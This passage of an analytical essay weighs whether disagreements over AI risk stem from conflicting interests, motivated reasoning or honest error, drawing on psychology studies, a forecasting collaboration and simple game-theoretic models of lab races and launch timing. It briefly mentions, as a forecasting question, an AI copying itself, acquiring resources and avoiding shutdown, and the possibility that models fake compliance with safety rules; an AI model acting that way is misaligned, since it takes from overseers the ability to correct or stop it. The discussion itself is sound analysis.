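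The researcher's anonymity is the best evidence here. If people lose grants for doubting the danger, the experts who remain will seem more unanimous than they are, and Ruthenis describes the same process inside a lab. But this evidence comes from only one person in one report. Tallinn's investment is harder to interpret than Salon suggests, because a shareholder in Anthropic has a financial reason to play down the risk of building AI. The word "engineered" implies an intention that nobody has shown. People who sincerely expected a catastrophe would also fund research, brief officials and talk to journalists.

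### Different enemies, different remedies

Conflict theorists would not all vote the same way on a law requiring frontier labs to test their models for catastrophic dangers. Someone who accepts Ruthenis's model should want the law, since a lab can't drop it as easily as a promise, and should expect the labs to weaken it. Bender and Hanna's readers may see it as another distraction from wrongful arrests and lost jobs. A critic of the safety movement will ask who would run the tests.

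They also disagree about the people involved. Ruthenis sees a safety researcher at Anthropic as a well-meaning person in a ruthless organisation. Bender and Hanna think she helps make the product sound impressive. A critic of the safety movement sees someone whose career depends on other people's fear.

People who see AI disputes as clashes of interest also disagree about accelerationists. Techdirt, a technology blog, accuses the effective accelerationist movement of an authoritarian impulse behind its optimism, because it tells people to "accelerate or die" and dismisses doubters as "decels" or "doomers". Bender and Hanna think accelerationists and doomers are selling the same thing. Ruthenis's model implies less about accelerationists, except that they openly recommend what a lab will do anyway. People who distrust the safety movement often welcome accelerationists as opponents of those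 who want to control everyone else's technology. But investors in AI gain from faster development, so the test of self-interest applies to accelerationists too.

Ruthenis's model suggests that labs will support regulators only while the rules are harmless. Hao thinks companies control regulators, while the critics of effective altruism think a well-funded movement does. Some officials and investors have accused one another's allies of regulatory capture.

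These accounts all recommend pressure over persuasion. For Ruthenis's readers, the obvious step is to bind the labs by law, and one suggested that a lab could prove its good faith by backing legislation to enforce its own voluntary commitments. Hao prefers organising, because AI companies need data, land, water and places to sell their products, and the people who own or use these things can refuse. In Depth Perception she suggests that parents, teachers and students form coalitions to agree on rules for AI in schools. She isn't against AI as such, and describes a Māori radio station in New Zealand that asked its community whether it wanted a speech-recognition tool, then collected a couple of hundred hours of donated recordings in a few days and built one. Bender and Hanna also recommend ridicule, which they practise on their podcast. Critics of the safety movement mostly want journalists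 to report who pays for the warnings.

### From benefit to falsehood, and from benefit to lying

All these arguments start from the observation that somebody benefits from a belief. That benefit does not show that the belief is false or that the person is lying.

Suppose that before hearing from anyone you think there is a 10% chance that some danger is real. A warning should change your odds according to how much likelier the speaker was to give it if the danger is real:

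odds after = odds before × Pr(warns, if real) / Pr(warns, if not real).

If you think there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, how much a warning should change your estimate depends on who gives it (the numbers here are invented). An independent expert might warn you 80% of the time if the danger is real and 20% if it isn't, so their warning should raise your estimate to about 31%. Someone who benefits from warning you might do so 90% of the time if the danger is real and 75% if it isn't, so their warning should raise it only to about 12%. If someone would warn you whatever the facts, your estimate should stay at 10%. So an incentive is a good reason to discount testimony, but discounting it completely only returns you to your original estimate.

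A warning is evidence against the danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when the danger isn't real. If labs talked about extinction mainly to distract from disappointing products, for example, the talk would be a sign of weak technology. Bender and Hanna's argument would be much stronger if they could show that pattern. Otherwise, showing that a claim is false requires evidence about the claim itself, such as a failed forecast or an independent test. The Human Brain Project's prediction was wrong because nobody had simulated a brain by 2019, regardless of whether its founder was paid.

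To show that somebody is lying, you need evidence of what they privately believe. The best kind is internal documents, which finally exposed the tobacco companies. Telling different audiences different things is also suspicious. Hao found that both the optimists and the pessimists at OpenAI thought Altman was one of them. This is decent evidence that he tells people what they want to hear, though a person with mixed views could leave both impressions without saying anything false.

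Conduct is weaker evidence of insincerity than critics tend to assume. Eye magazine quotes a passage in which Bender and Hanna say that people who really cared about humanity's future would be working to cut carbon emissions, not racing to build models that use more energy. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone within ten years has little reason to put the climate first. Salon asks why Tallinn funds the race if it frightens him, but his investment is consistent with his fear if he believes that a careful lab makes disaster less likely. He may be wrong, and the belief would be convenient for an investor, but he wouldn't be lying about his fear.

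In 2019, Alexander objected to Taylor that honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning should not be called a "scam". Taylor answered that she didn't know how conscious Bernie Madoff was of lying, but he certainly ran a pyramid scheme, and such schemes often work by keeping things unconscious. She is right that investors lose their money either way. But whether the person running the scheme knows he is lying matters to whoever has to stop it. An investigator may find the truth in a liar's emails, while the emails of a man who has fooled himself will match what he said in public.

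## The case that incentives shape what people sincerely believe

A third explanation of AI disputes starts from the fact that people can sincerely believe what suits them. When the head of a frontier lab says that his company makes the world safer, he means it, but he would probably think differently if he worked somewhere else.

Scott Alexander holds a version of this view. In *Why I Am Not A Conflict Theorist* (2025), he argued that motivated reasoning explains a great deal about politics and material interests explain surprisingly little.

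### The free-rider argument

Suppose you earn $1 million a year and a proposed tax cut would save you $50,000. Alexander thinks that if you were purely selfish, you would do nothing to get it passed, whereas a simple conflict theorist would expect you to put in almost $50,000 worth of money or effort. If a million rich people are already campaigning, one more won't change the result, and you will get any tax cut they win without helping. If nobody else is campaigning, you will lose anyway. Economists call this a free-rider problem because each person wants the benefit but would rather others supply the money and effort.

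A selfish person should act only if

(increase in the chance of winning) × (gain from winning) > (cost of acting).

In Alexander's example, a lone campaigner raises the chance of success from zero to 0.000001%, so the expected gain is 0.00000001 × $50,000, or a twentieth of a cent. People who spend their evenings on politics must want something besides the money.

Alexander's main example is a tax deduction. Before 2017, Americans could subtract their state and local taxes from the income on which they paid federal tax. He estimates that this saved someone earning $150,000 in a high-tax state about $10,000 a year. Republicans then capped the deduction, which he estimates cost well-paid professionals in Democratic states about 5% of their salaries. These people run much of the media and the Democratic Party, so a conflict theorist should expect them to have talked about little else. They barely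 mentioned it, and the Democrats left the cap in place for four years in power.

People argue fiercely about COVID vaccines, even though hardly anyone benefits from being wrong about them. If the vaccines are bad, a few drug companies gain from praising them, but the hundred million or so Americans who support them are risking their own children's health for nothing. If the vaccines are good, their opponents are the ones taking that risk. Either way, one side has made a terrible mistake. Somebody may well have profited from the propaganda behind it, but the people who believed that propaganda were sincere.

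Age is also a poor guide to opinions on lockdowns. Old people were slightly less likely than young people to support lockdowns, even though COVID was much more dangerous to the old. Alexander concedes that taxes, labour unions and health care may involve real conflicts of material interest.

Later events partly undercut the tax example. Most of the people who stood to gain from a higher cap had kept quiet, as Alexander said, but in July 2025 Congress raised it from $10,000 to $40,000. A handful of House Republicans from high-tax states secured the increase by threatening to vote against the whole budget bill, which needed their votes to pass.

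Alexander thinks that if money doesn't drive politics, self-esteem does. In his account, rich people fight tax rises because campaigners call them parasites, and they want to keep believing that they earned their fortunes and helped their country. He suspects that many of the campaigners care more about the insult than about the revenue. Self-esteem avoids the free-rider problem because people enjoy feeling righteous whether or not their side wins. He distinguishes it from status, since a conspiracy theorist may lose all his friends and still feel good about not following the crowd.

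Alexander noticed that this theory might explain anything. In his account, people like to show off the virtues their own side admires and show contempt for the virtues the other side admires, and these two motives together cover most political positions. He replied that no theory of society can be very elegant and that political positions need historical explanations, which is a weak defence. His examples are better evidence against a simple conflict theory than for the importance of self-esteem.

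He was more persuasive about sincerity. Opponents of vaccines will admit that they enjoy annoying experts, but nobody would let their child get measles just to do that. They also study neuroimmunology in detail, as if they cared about the answer. He also thinks that strong evidence can overcome this kind of bias. A long public debate about whether COVID escaped from a laboratory changed many minds, and Democrats accepted that they had lost the 2024 election, even though it would have been more flattering to believe they had won in a landslide. People want to feel reasonable as well as right, so they will abandon a position when they can't hold it and still feel reasonable.

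### Where a few people can tip the outcome

Alexander made an exception for people powerful enough that their support alone could make a coalition win, and suggested Elon Musk as an example. In AI, the exception covers many of the people whose motives are in dispute.

In a hypothetical example, an investor has a $1 billion stake in a frontier lab and would lose 5% of it, or $50 million, if a safety bill passed. If his donations and phone calls make the bill one percentage point less likely to pass, they are worth $500,000 to him, so he has a selfish reason to spend $400,000 on them. An engineer at the same lab with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000, but nothing she does will noticeably change the odds, so she has as little reason to lobby as Alexander's millionaire. Her employer can lobby for her, though, and it pays its lobbyists out of company funds, which solves the free-rider problem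 for all its shareholders.

The argument also applies only to political action. A salary goes to the person who does the job, whatever happens to everyone else. The LessWrong reader who compared an AI programmer to a tourist flying to Bali used the same arithmetic as Alexander, but concluded that a selfish person had a reason to carry on. The engineer has too little influence to gain from either lobbying or refusing the job.

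Similarly, being wrong about the danger of AI would change almost nothing about her own future, while a comfortable opinion makes every working day more pleasant. The economist Bryan Caplan calls this rational irrationality: people indulge in false beliefs when those beliefs do them little harm. The free-rider argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that most people choose their politics by selfish calculation, but it also implies that they have more room for motivated reasoning. This applies less to the head of a lab, because his own errors could kill him.

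### How a belief moves

The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people engaged in motivated reasoning reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that would look reasonable to an outsider. They search harder for evidence that supports it and demand more from evidence against it, so the conclusion can be biased even when each step looks fair.

Suppose a researcher starts out 50% sure that her lab's work is safe and considers ten arguments that together should leave her at 50%. She leans slightly towards the convenient answer, so each argument leaves her odds that the work is safe 1.25 times as high as it should. After ten arguments, her odds are 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, times as high as they should be, and she is 90% sure. If she then sees evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the work is dangerous than if it is safe, she drops to about 9%. An unbiased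 colleague would drop to about 1%, but the two would now agree on what to do.

This is how a bias can yield to strong evidence, as Alexander says, and it suggests that bias does the most harm where strong evidence is lacking. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence and seen what it does, so people have to judge the danger largely from many inconclusive arguments, and a small bias can decide what they conclude.

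Jan Kulveit, who leads ACS, a group in Prague that does theoretical research on AI alignment, described these incentives in August 2026 in a comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo's post accused alignment researchers of helping the labs build more capable AI in the name of safety. Kulveit thought Ngo underestimated how hard it is to refuse. In early 2023 his own group had noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them somewhere to write down their thoughts. The group published none of them and went back to theory. Researchers get no credit for discoveries they keep to themselves, and the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued those ideas, it might have grown and its members might have become richer and better known.

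Few people in that position think, "I will help kill everyone for a pile of money." According to Kulveit, their beliefs shift until the well-paid work seems harmless or even helpful. He calls the pull of money, status and power an "epistemic distortion field", and thinks it affects people's unspoken hunches as well as the reasons they give. Intelligence doesn't protect them, because smarter people invent more sophisticated justifications.

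Suppose a researcher believes that making AI more capable brings catastrophe closer, and a frontier lab offers her a job doing exactly that. At first she has to choose between the salary and her principles. Then it occurs to her that somebody else will take the job if she doesn't, and later that this person would probably care less about safety. After a year among colleagues who agree, she believes that her work lowers the risk, and she no longer sees a conflict between the salary and her principles. She never chooses money over safety, so her friends can't observe her doing it.

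Each of those thoughts might be correct, which makes the process hard to notice in oneself. Another commenter on Ngo's post suggested something to look for. People who conclude that speeding up AI makes it safer, the commenter wrote, are committing "a kind of accounting fraud" because they take credit for the good effects of their work and assume that the bad effects would have happened anyway. The researcher in the example does this when she says that, without her, the lab would still build the system but wouldn't make it safe.

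John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that Kulveit's points were true but were missing a mood. He wrote that he could very likely earn ten times his income by working on AI capabilities, but that he wants to stay alive much more than he wants a few million dollars. In his view, anyone who keeps that in mind will see that taking money to hasten everyone's death is an idiotic bargain. He allowed that a risky trade sometimes makes sense on reflection, but he suspects that someone who starts reflecting without feeling how bad the trade seems is looking for an excuse.

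Kulveit answered that he knew perhaps a few dozen people who could resist in a sensible way. He thought that in most others who resist, fear of doom has come to override everything else they want, much as fear of hell keeps some people from having sex. He considered this unhealthy and bad for original research, and he preferred changing the incentives to relying on self-sacrifice. Wentworth agreed that the description fits most people. His own defence is to treat any pull towards money or mainstream status as a trap, even in matters unrelated to AI, because he thinks following it mostly makes people conform. He thought others could learn this in principle, but that most would have to learn it from painful experience.

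Some readers found all this too gloomy. One pointed out that nearly everyone on earth manages not to work at an AI lab. Another had given up a job to help lead PauseAI in Germany and had hardly any money left, but saw well-paid friends as the ones making a sacrifice. (The same person admitted to hoping, while writing the comment, that Kulveit and Ngo would be impressed.)

Wentworth and Kulveit agree about what usually happens and disagree mainly about whether people can train themselves out of it. The harder problem for Kulveit's account is that someone who joins a lab and changes her mind for good reasons looks just like someone whose beliefs have been distorted by incentives. Lab employees can also make the same argument about a researcher whose friends and funders all expect doom, since she is under distorting pressures too. Cases where people didn't choose their side can help distinguish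 distorted beliefs from well-founded ones.

### How well self-interest predicts opinion

People generally overestimate selfishness, which matters when looking for bias. In 1998, the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner compared the actual effect of self-interest with the effect people expected. They asked students whether they would give blood, with or without payment, and how many of their fellow students would. Payment made less difference than the students predicted. People also expected smokers and non-smokers to disagree about smoking restrictions more than they did.

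*The norm of self-interest* (Miller, 2001) attributes this to a norm in Western cultures that self-interest both is and ought to be a powerful motive. The norm leads people to talk and act as though they cared more about their material interests than they do. *Understanding the norm of self-interest* (Ylikoski, 2022) describes Miller's norm as a widely accepted folk theory that appears scientific. If Miller is right, outsiders will tend to exaggerate how much a lab's employees care about their shares, and an employee who says he is only there for the money may be exaggerating too.

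In ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self-interest*, the psychologists Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban say that self-interest is a major influence on opinions and party loyalty, though not the only one. Most political scientists disagree and consider it a weak predictor of political views. According to Reason (2015), Weeden and Kurzban count behaviour as self-interested if it advances any of a range of people's typical goals, which can include much more than money.

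Caplan defended the consensus on Econlib (2015). He had spent over a thousand hours with the data, and he makes his graduate students look for issues on which self-interest predicts opinions well. Most find little or nothing. Weeden replied that they risked talking past each other, and Caplan responded in *Rejoinder to Weeden*. Besides the definition, they disagreed about which other facts about people to hold constant when measuring the effect of self-interest.

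Estimates of how much self-interest affects opinion can depend on whether a study compares people within the same party. Suppose unemployed people are 20 points more likely than others to want higher benefits, but only 5 points more likely than others in their own party. If losing a job pushed them towards that party, the 5-point figure leaves out most of the effect of self-interest. If their upbringing gave them both their party and a worse chance of finding work, the 20-point figure exaggerates it. It's hard to tell from a survey taken at a single moment which happened.

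Weeden and Kurzban's broad definition also brings them closer to Alexander and Kulveit than they might seem, because it covers the respect and friends that people typically want as well as money. In Penn Arts & Sciences Magazine's *Democracy May Be Less Deliberative Than You Think*, Kurzban allows that self-interest may not matter in areas far from everyday concerns. Human extinction is such an area for most voters, but not for someone who has to decide whether to delay a release, so studies of voters are a poor guide to what goes on inside a lab.

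### Auditors and hired agents

Auditors are a better comparison. A company pays an accounting firm to check its books, and the firm wants to be hired again. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether this kind of relationship changes what people privately believe or only what they say.

In their first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms judged five cases in which the rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. This difference is modest but statistically significant, while the two groups' own valuations did not differ significantly. However, nobody was actually paying the auditors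 to favour the company. They also had good reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

The second experiment separated public statements from private beliefs. It put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of an imaginary company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients on the price. Then they privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation. The experts had valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' agents put it at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Lying would have made them less likely to earn the bonus, so they presumably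 believed what they wrote.

They also had little idea how far off they were. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a third experiment with the same design, 57% of agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were.

Surprisingly, how agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's success, and some could hope for more business afterwards. Being on a client's side was enough to shift their estimates. In the third experiment, getting to know the client made no significant difference either.

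These experiments are the best evidence that sincere beliefs follow a person's role. Moore and colleagues assigned the roles themselves, so the sellers' agents can't have taken the role because they already thought the company was valuable. The evidence that money doesn't matter is much weaker. There were only 56 agents across three pay schemes, and the sums were small. Some agents got a flat $9, while others got $3 and the hope of up to $10 in future business. A much larger stake, such as $10 million in shares, might affect beliefs more.

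Still, the results suggest that critics of the labs may pay too much attention to salaries and too little to what people do at work. A policy researcher who writes her company's replies to every safety bill is practising one side of the argument, and so is someone whose job at a nonprofit is to write warnings. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process moral seduction, because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Asking such people to be impartial is unlikely to help, since the agents in the experiment failed to be impartial even when offered a bonus for accuracy. It would be better to give the decision to someone who never had to argue for either side.

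### How rivals read each other

Loyalty also affects what people believe about their opponents' motives. Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans why one of the two parties engaged in political conflict. People asked about their own party attributed its involvement more to love of its own side (an average score of 4.47) than to hatred of the other side (3.63). People asked about the opposing party attributed its involvement more to hatred (4.56) than to love (3.53).

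Israelis and Palestinians showed the same pattern. A sample of 497 Israelis thought that love motivated their own side's violence more than hatred did, and that hatred was the stronger motive for Palestinian violence. A sample of 1,266 Palestinians also saw the other side as the hateful one, though they rated their own side's love (3.34) barely above its hatred (3.29). Among another 498 Israelis, those who saw Palestinians as more hateful were somewhat less willing to negotiate, with a correlation of −0.23.

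Waytz and colleagues tried to weaken the bias by asking some of those Israelis to imagine how a typical Palestinian cares for his family and feels pain when a loved one dies, but this made no difference. Money worked better in an experiment with 331 Democrats and Republicans. Those with no incentive rated the other party 5.27 for hatred and 3.89 for love. Those who could earn a bonus for accuracy rated it 4.35 for hatred and 4.70 for love, and were slightly more optimistic about reaching an agreement.

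The bonus may have led participants to guess how the other party would describe itself, which isn't necessarily the truth. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency in people's answers, not an error. The studies also don't translate directly to AI, where critics accuse the labs of greed more often than hatred. But they are a good reason to be suspicious when a safety advocate concludes that all accelerationists have base motives, or when an accelerationist concludes the same about safety advocates. The effect of the bonus also suggests that people can describe an opponent more generously when they have a reason to try.

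### What sceptics and worried experts disagreed about

If motives were behind most disagreement about AI, patient discussion between informed people should have little effect. But discussion would also have little effect if they disagreed about facts that nobody can yet check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt to find out why the two sides continue to disagree.

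In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 worried participants were specialists recommended by the wider effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Over eight weeks they read, argued and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

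The median sceptic's estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's went from 25% to 20%, but not always because of the sceptics' arguments. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues' full report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, notes that six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started giving AI after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, which doesn't fit the simple version of mistake theory, in which one side just hasn't heard the other's case.

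The participants also didn't expect events to settle the matter soon. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar organisation would report before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. To show how far a fairly informative question can move a forecast, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who starts at 1% and gives some alarming event a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, he goes up to 3.37%, still far below 20%, and if it doesn't, he goes down to 0.41%.

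The groups agreed about more than these numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried participants a 40% chance, that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction or a very large fall in population or well-being, within the next thousand years. They differed mostly about speed. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

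This disagreement came from two different ways of thinking about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. The worried participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when a more intelligent species arrived, and put more trust in long theoretical arguments. Some sceptics thought even a 1% risk was far too high, and one saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity. The dispute is a good example of hard mistake theory, because the two groups wanted the same thing but couldn't agree on how to forecast something unprecedented.

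Rosenberg and colleagues wondered how much of the disagreement came from explicit arguments and how much from worldviews or motivated reasoning. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This could reflect conformity, though they thought it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence.

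A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the worried side had more reason to be biased. If AI safety researchers are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2% rather than 0.1%. The commenter granted that superforecasters might have biases too. One likely source is their reputation, which they earned on questions where forecasters usually do well by assuming that nothing dramatic will happen.

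The project compared people by how worried they were, not by employer, so it can't show how working for a frontier lab or owning shares in one affects a forecast. A survey comparing lab employees with everyone else would come closer, but any difference might only mean that the people who fear AI least are the ones who apply. Researchers could learn more by asking people for their estimates before they join a lab and again a few years later, then comparing the change with that in people who turned down similar offers. Even then, the employees might have learned something inside the lab that justified their new opinion.

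## Do AI builders, accelerationists and the public want different things?

Leake argued that AI builders share everyone else's interests because a disaster would kill them too. But people who stand to lose the same amount can expect very different gains, and then they will disagree about how much risk to take.

### Equal losses and unequal gains

Suppose a disaster would cost anyone 100 units of whatever they care about. If a company builds a powerful AI and nothing goes wrong, the builder gains 30, in wealth, fame and influence, while a bystander gains 2. (All these numbers are invented.) Let *p* be the probability of disaster. The builder does better by going ahead if

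30(1 − *p*) > 100*p*,

which holds as long as *p* is below 30/130, or about 23%. The bystander's condition is 2(1 − *p*) > 100*p*, so she consents only if *p* is below about 2%.

If both of them put the risk at 10%, the builder expects to gain 27 − 10 = 17 and the bystander expects to lose 8.2. He therefore wants to proceed and she wants to stop him, although neither has made a mistake. New evidence would make them agree only if it moved their estimate of the risk below 2% or above 23%. The median forecasts of the AI specialists and the worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies both lie between those figures.

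The builder and the bystander disagree only because he would gain 30 and she would gain 2. If she also gained 30, they would agree at every level of risk. Leake's argument assumes roughly equal gains, because it denies that the head of OpenAI would get a better utopia than anyone else. The builder could also win the bystander's consent by sharing his gain. At a 10% risk she would need a gain of just over 11, which he could easily give her out of his 30 if she were the only bystander, but he couldn't give that much to eight billion people.

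### Two labs that agree on every number

Builders also compete with one another. Suppose two labs agree that the risk of disaster is 2% if both wait until they have done more safety work, 8% if one of them races ahead, and 15% if both race. The prize is again worth 30. A lab that races alone wins it, and otherwise each lab has an even chance, worth 15. A disaster costs each of them 100. Their expected results are then:

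both wait: 0.98 × 15 − 0.02 × 100 = 12.7 each
one races: 0.92 × 30 − 0.08 × 100 = 19.6 for the racer, and −0.08 × 100 = −8 for the other
both race: 0.85 × 15 − 0.15 × 100 = −2.25 each

| | Lab B waits | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | A 12.7, B 12.7 | A −8, B 19.6 |
| Lab A races | A 19.6, B −8 | A −2.25, B −2.25 |

If B waits, A does better by racing (19.6) than by waiting (12.7). If B races, A still does better by racing (−2.25) than by waiting (−8). The same reasoning applies to B, so both race, and each ends up about 15 points worse off than if both had waited. The bystander has no choice to make and does worst of all. She still gains 2 if all goes well, but she expects to lose 13.3.

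Both labs in this race want a safe AI and would like to be the one that sells it, so they share the same ends, and neither is mistaken. Both would vote for a rule that made them wait. A fine of 7 for racing would be enough to make waiting the better choice for each lab, whatever the other did. If the other lab waited, racing would bring 12.6 and waiting 12.7. If the other lab raced, racing would bring −9.25 and waiting −8. So a lab that asks for regulation while building as fast as it can may be sincere, although an insincere lab could do the same.

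Argument could still help by changing how much each lab thinks it would lose in a disaster. If each lab put its loss from a disaster at more than 215, about seven times the value of the prize, waiting would be better whatever the other lab did. A good conversation might move someone who has never pictured his own death from 100 to more than 215, but it would take a rule to make someone wait if he has already pictured it and still says 100.

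### Accelerationists who dispute the facts

Accelerationists want AI sooner for several reasons, and one person can have more than one of them. Matthew Barnett, who co-founded a start-up that aims to automate work, relies heavily on factual claims. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) writes that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that delaying it would not reduce the risk much. Planes, lifts and anaesthetics became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks AI is improving in the same way, since language models have become better at doing what users want and at keeping to their safety rules. He sees almost no support for the idea that they are faking this, beyond the fact that they conceivably could be.

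He would accept a year's delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a decade's delay for one point. He estimates that nearly a billion people whom faster medical progress might have saved would die in those ten years. That is roughly 100 million a year, or a little over 1% of everyone alive. If we count only living people, as he does here, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk by more than about one point. Someone who accepts this trade-off but thinks a year of safety work would lower the risk by three points should want the delay. The two would disagree only about how much safety work can reduce the risk, which fits hard mistake theory.

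One of his readers, titotal, pointed out that learning from use is a reason for gradual progress, because people find it harder to adapt when everything changes quickly. The comparison with planes is also weak because investigators can study a crash and fix the next plane, but nobody would be left to investigate a superintelligence that killed everyone. Barnett's method works only if the early failures are small enough for people to survive and learn from them.

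Another reader suggested speeding up tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, while slowing down language models. Barnett doubts that anyone can separate the benefits from the danger this way. He says more money for medical research in 1925 would not have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed an industry that could liquefy helium on a large scale. He expects cures for ageing and cancer to need similarly broad progress, and therefore general-purpose AI agents, which are dangerous for the same reason they are useful.

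Delay could also lead to deaths by prolonging other dangers. McAleese (2022) notes in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that a superintelligence could reduce most of these, such as engineered diseases. Delaying it therefore tends to make humanity safer if AI is a large part of the total danger, and less safe if it is a small part. Two people who care only about human survival can disagree about delay because they estimate AI's share of the danger differently.

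### Whose lives count

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out the case for both sides of one of them. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction was worth more than getting advanced technology sooner, because the future could contain an enormous number of people. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asked what would be best for people alive now, and compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

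He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that a superintelligence which could cure ageing would raise this to about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching it now and never launching it, launching gives people a longer life on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If the AI gave people only 20 more years, the limit would be 33%.

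The same assumption changes the example of the builder and the bystander. If losing 40 years counts as 100, then gaining another 1,360 counts as 3,400, and the builder's extra 28 hardly matters. Both would accept a risk of up to 97%. If Bostrom is right about medicine, then builders and bystanders do have nearly the same interests, as Leake says, but those interests favour building the AI.

Of course, nobody has to choose between now and never. Safety work lowers the risk over time, while people go on dying. In Bostrom's simplest model of timing, the best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

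(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate today (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives about 19%. People who started with a 50% risk should wait about nine years, and people who started with 15% should launch at once.

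*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) does a similar calculation for humanity's survival. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, humanity should wait until the risk from AI falls to about 1%. But a government that fears nuclear war is in more danger than humanity is, so it will accept a higher risk from AI. The table applies the two models to four cases, assuming that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year.

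| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger without superintelligence | Risk at which to launch |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity as a whole | 0.1% | about 1% |
| A government with a 1% yearly risk of destruction | 1% | about 9% |
| An average person alive today | 2.5% | about 19% |
| A person with 8 years left to live | 12.5% | about 54% |

All four agree on how dangerous the AI is and how fast it is getting safer. They disagree about when to launch because they already face different amounts of danger or care about different people. Bostrom writes of "conflicts between different demographics" and says the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence earlier than comfortable people do. He adds that love for family probably makes little difference overall, since old people worry about their grandchildren and young people about their parents.

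Binder concludes that publishing safety research can make extinction more likely. Suppose somebody publishes a technique that cuts the risk from 12% to 8%. The threatened government will now launch, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk is 1%. Publishing good research is the natural remedy for honest error, but in this case it does harm even though nobody has made an error.

A critic on LessWrong objected that Bostrom's conclusion follows almost automatically from leaving future people out. The critic argued that any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until they died. Bostrom answered that governments nevertheless spend much more on the current population than on future generations. He added that he doesn't think the interests of existing people are all that matters, only that they may be one part of a more plausible view.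 In the preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he explains that he had meant to analyse the other perspective too, but left it out because the text was getting too long.

Both may be right about the public. Most people would hate the idea of human extinction, and most would also take a drug that gave them another century of life without asking how it affected humanity's chances of surviving to the year 5000. Nobody in the exchange had evidence about how people would weigh their own longer lives against humanity's survival.

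The critic's better point was that people who want AI mainly because it might save those now alive could move some of the money spent on it to ageing research, with practically no risk of extinction. By the critic's estimate, the world spends about $200 billion a year on AI research and less than $10 billion on ageing research. Barnett's helium story is one answer, since it implies that more money for ageing research would achieve little without better AI. But that is a factual claim, and anyone who uses it should be able to say what evidence would make them prefer the medical research.

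Bostrom is also more cautious than his paper's reception suggests. He expects safety work to go fastest just after the first sufficiently capable system exists, when researchers can study that system directly. So he favours moving quickly to that point and then being ready to pause, perhaps for months or a few years. He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, nonetheless summarised the paper under a heading that ended "so we should go for it". In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called accelerationism abhorrent in the present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so he sees the same trade-off as a reason to slow down.

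In a footnote, Bostrom also raises a worry that a conflict theorist might share, that a pause might never end. If the people who control it are always healthy and not very old, each new group will have a good reason to wait a few more decades, while the old and sick keep dying.

### Accelerationists who welcome successors

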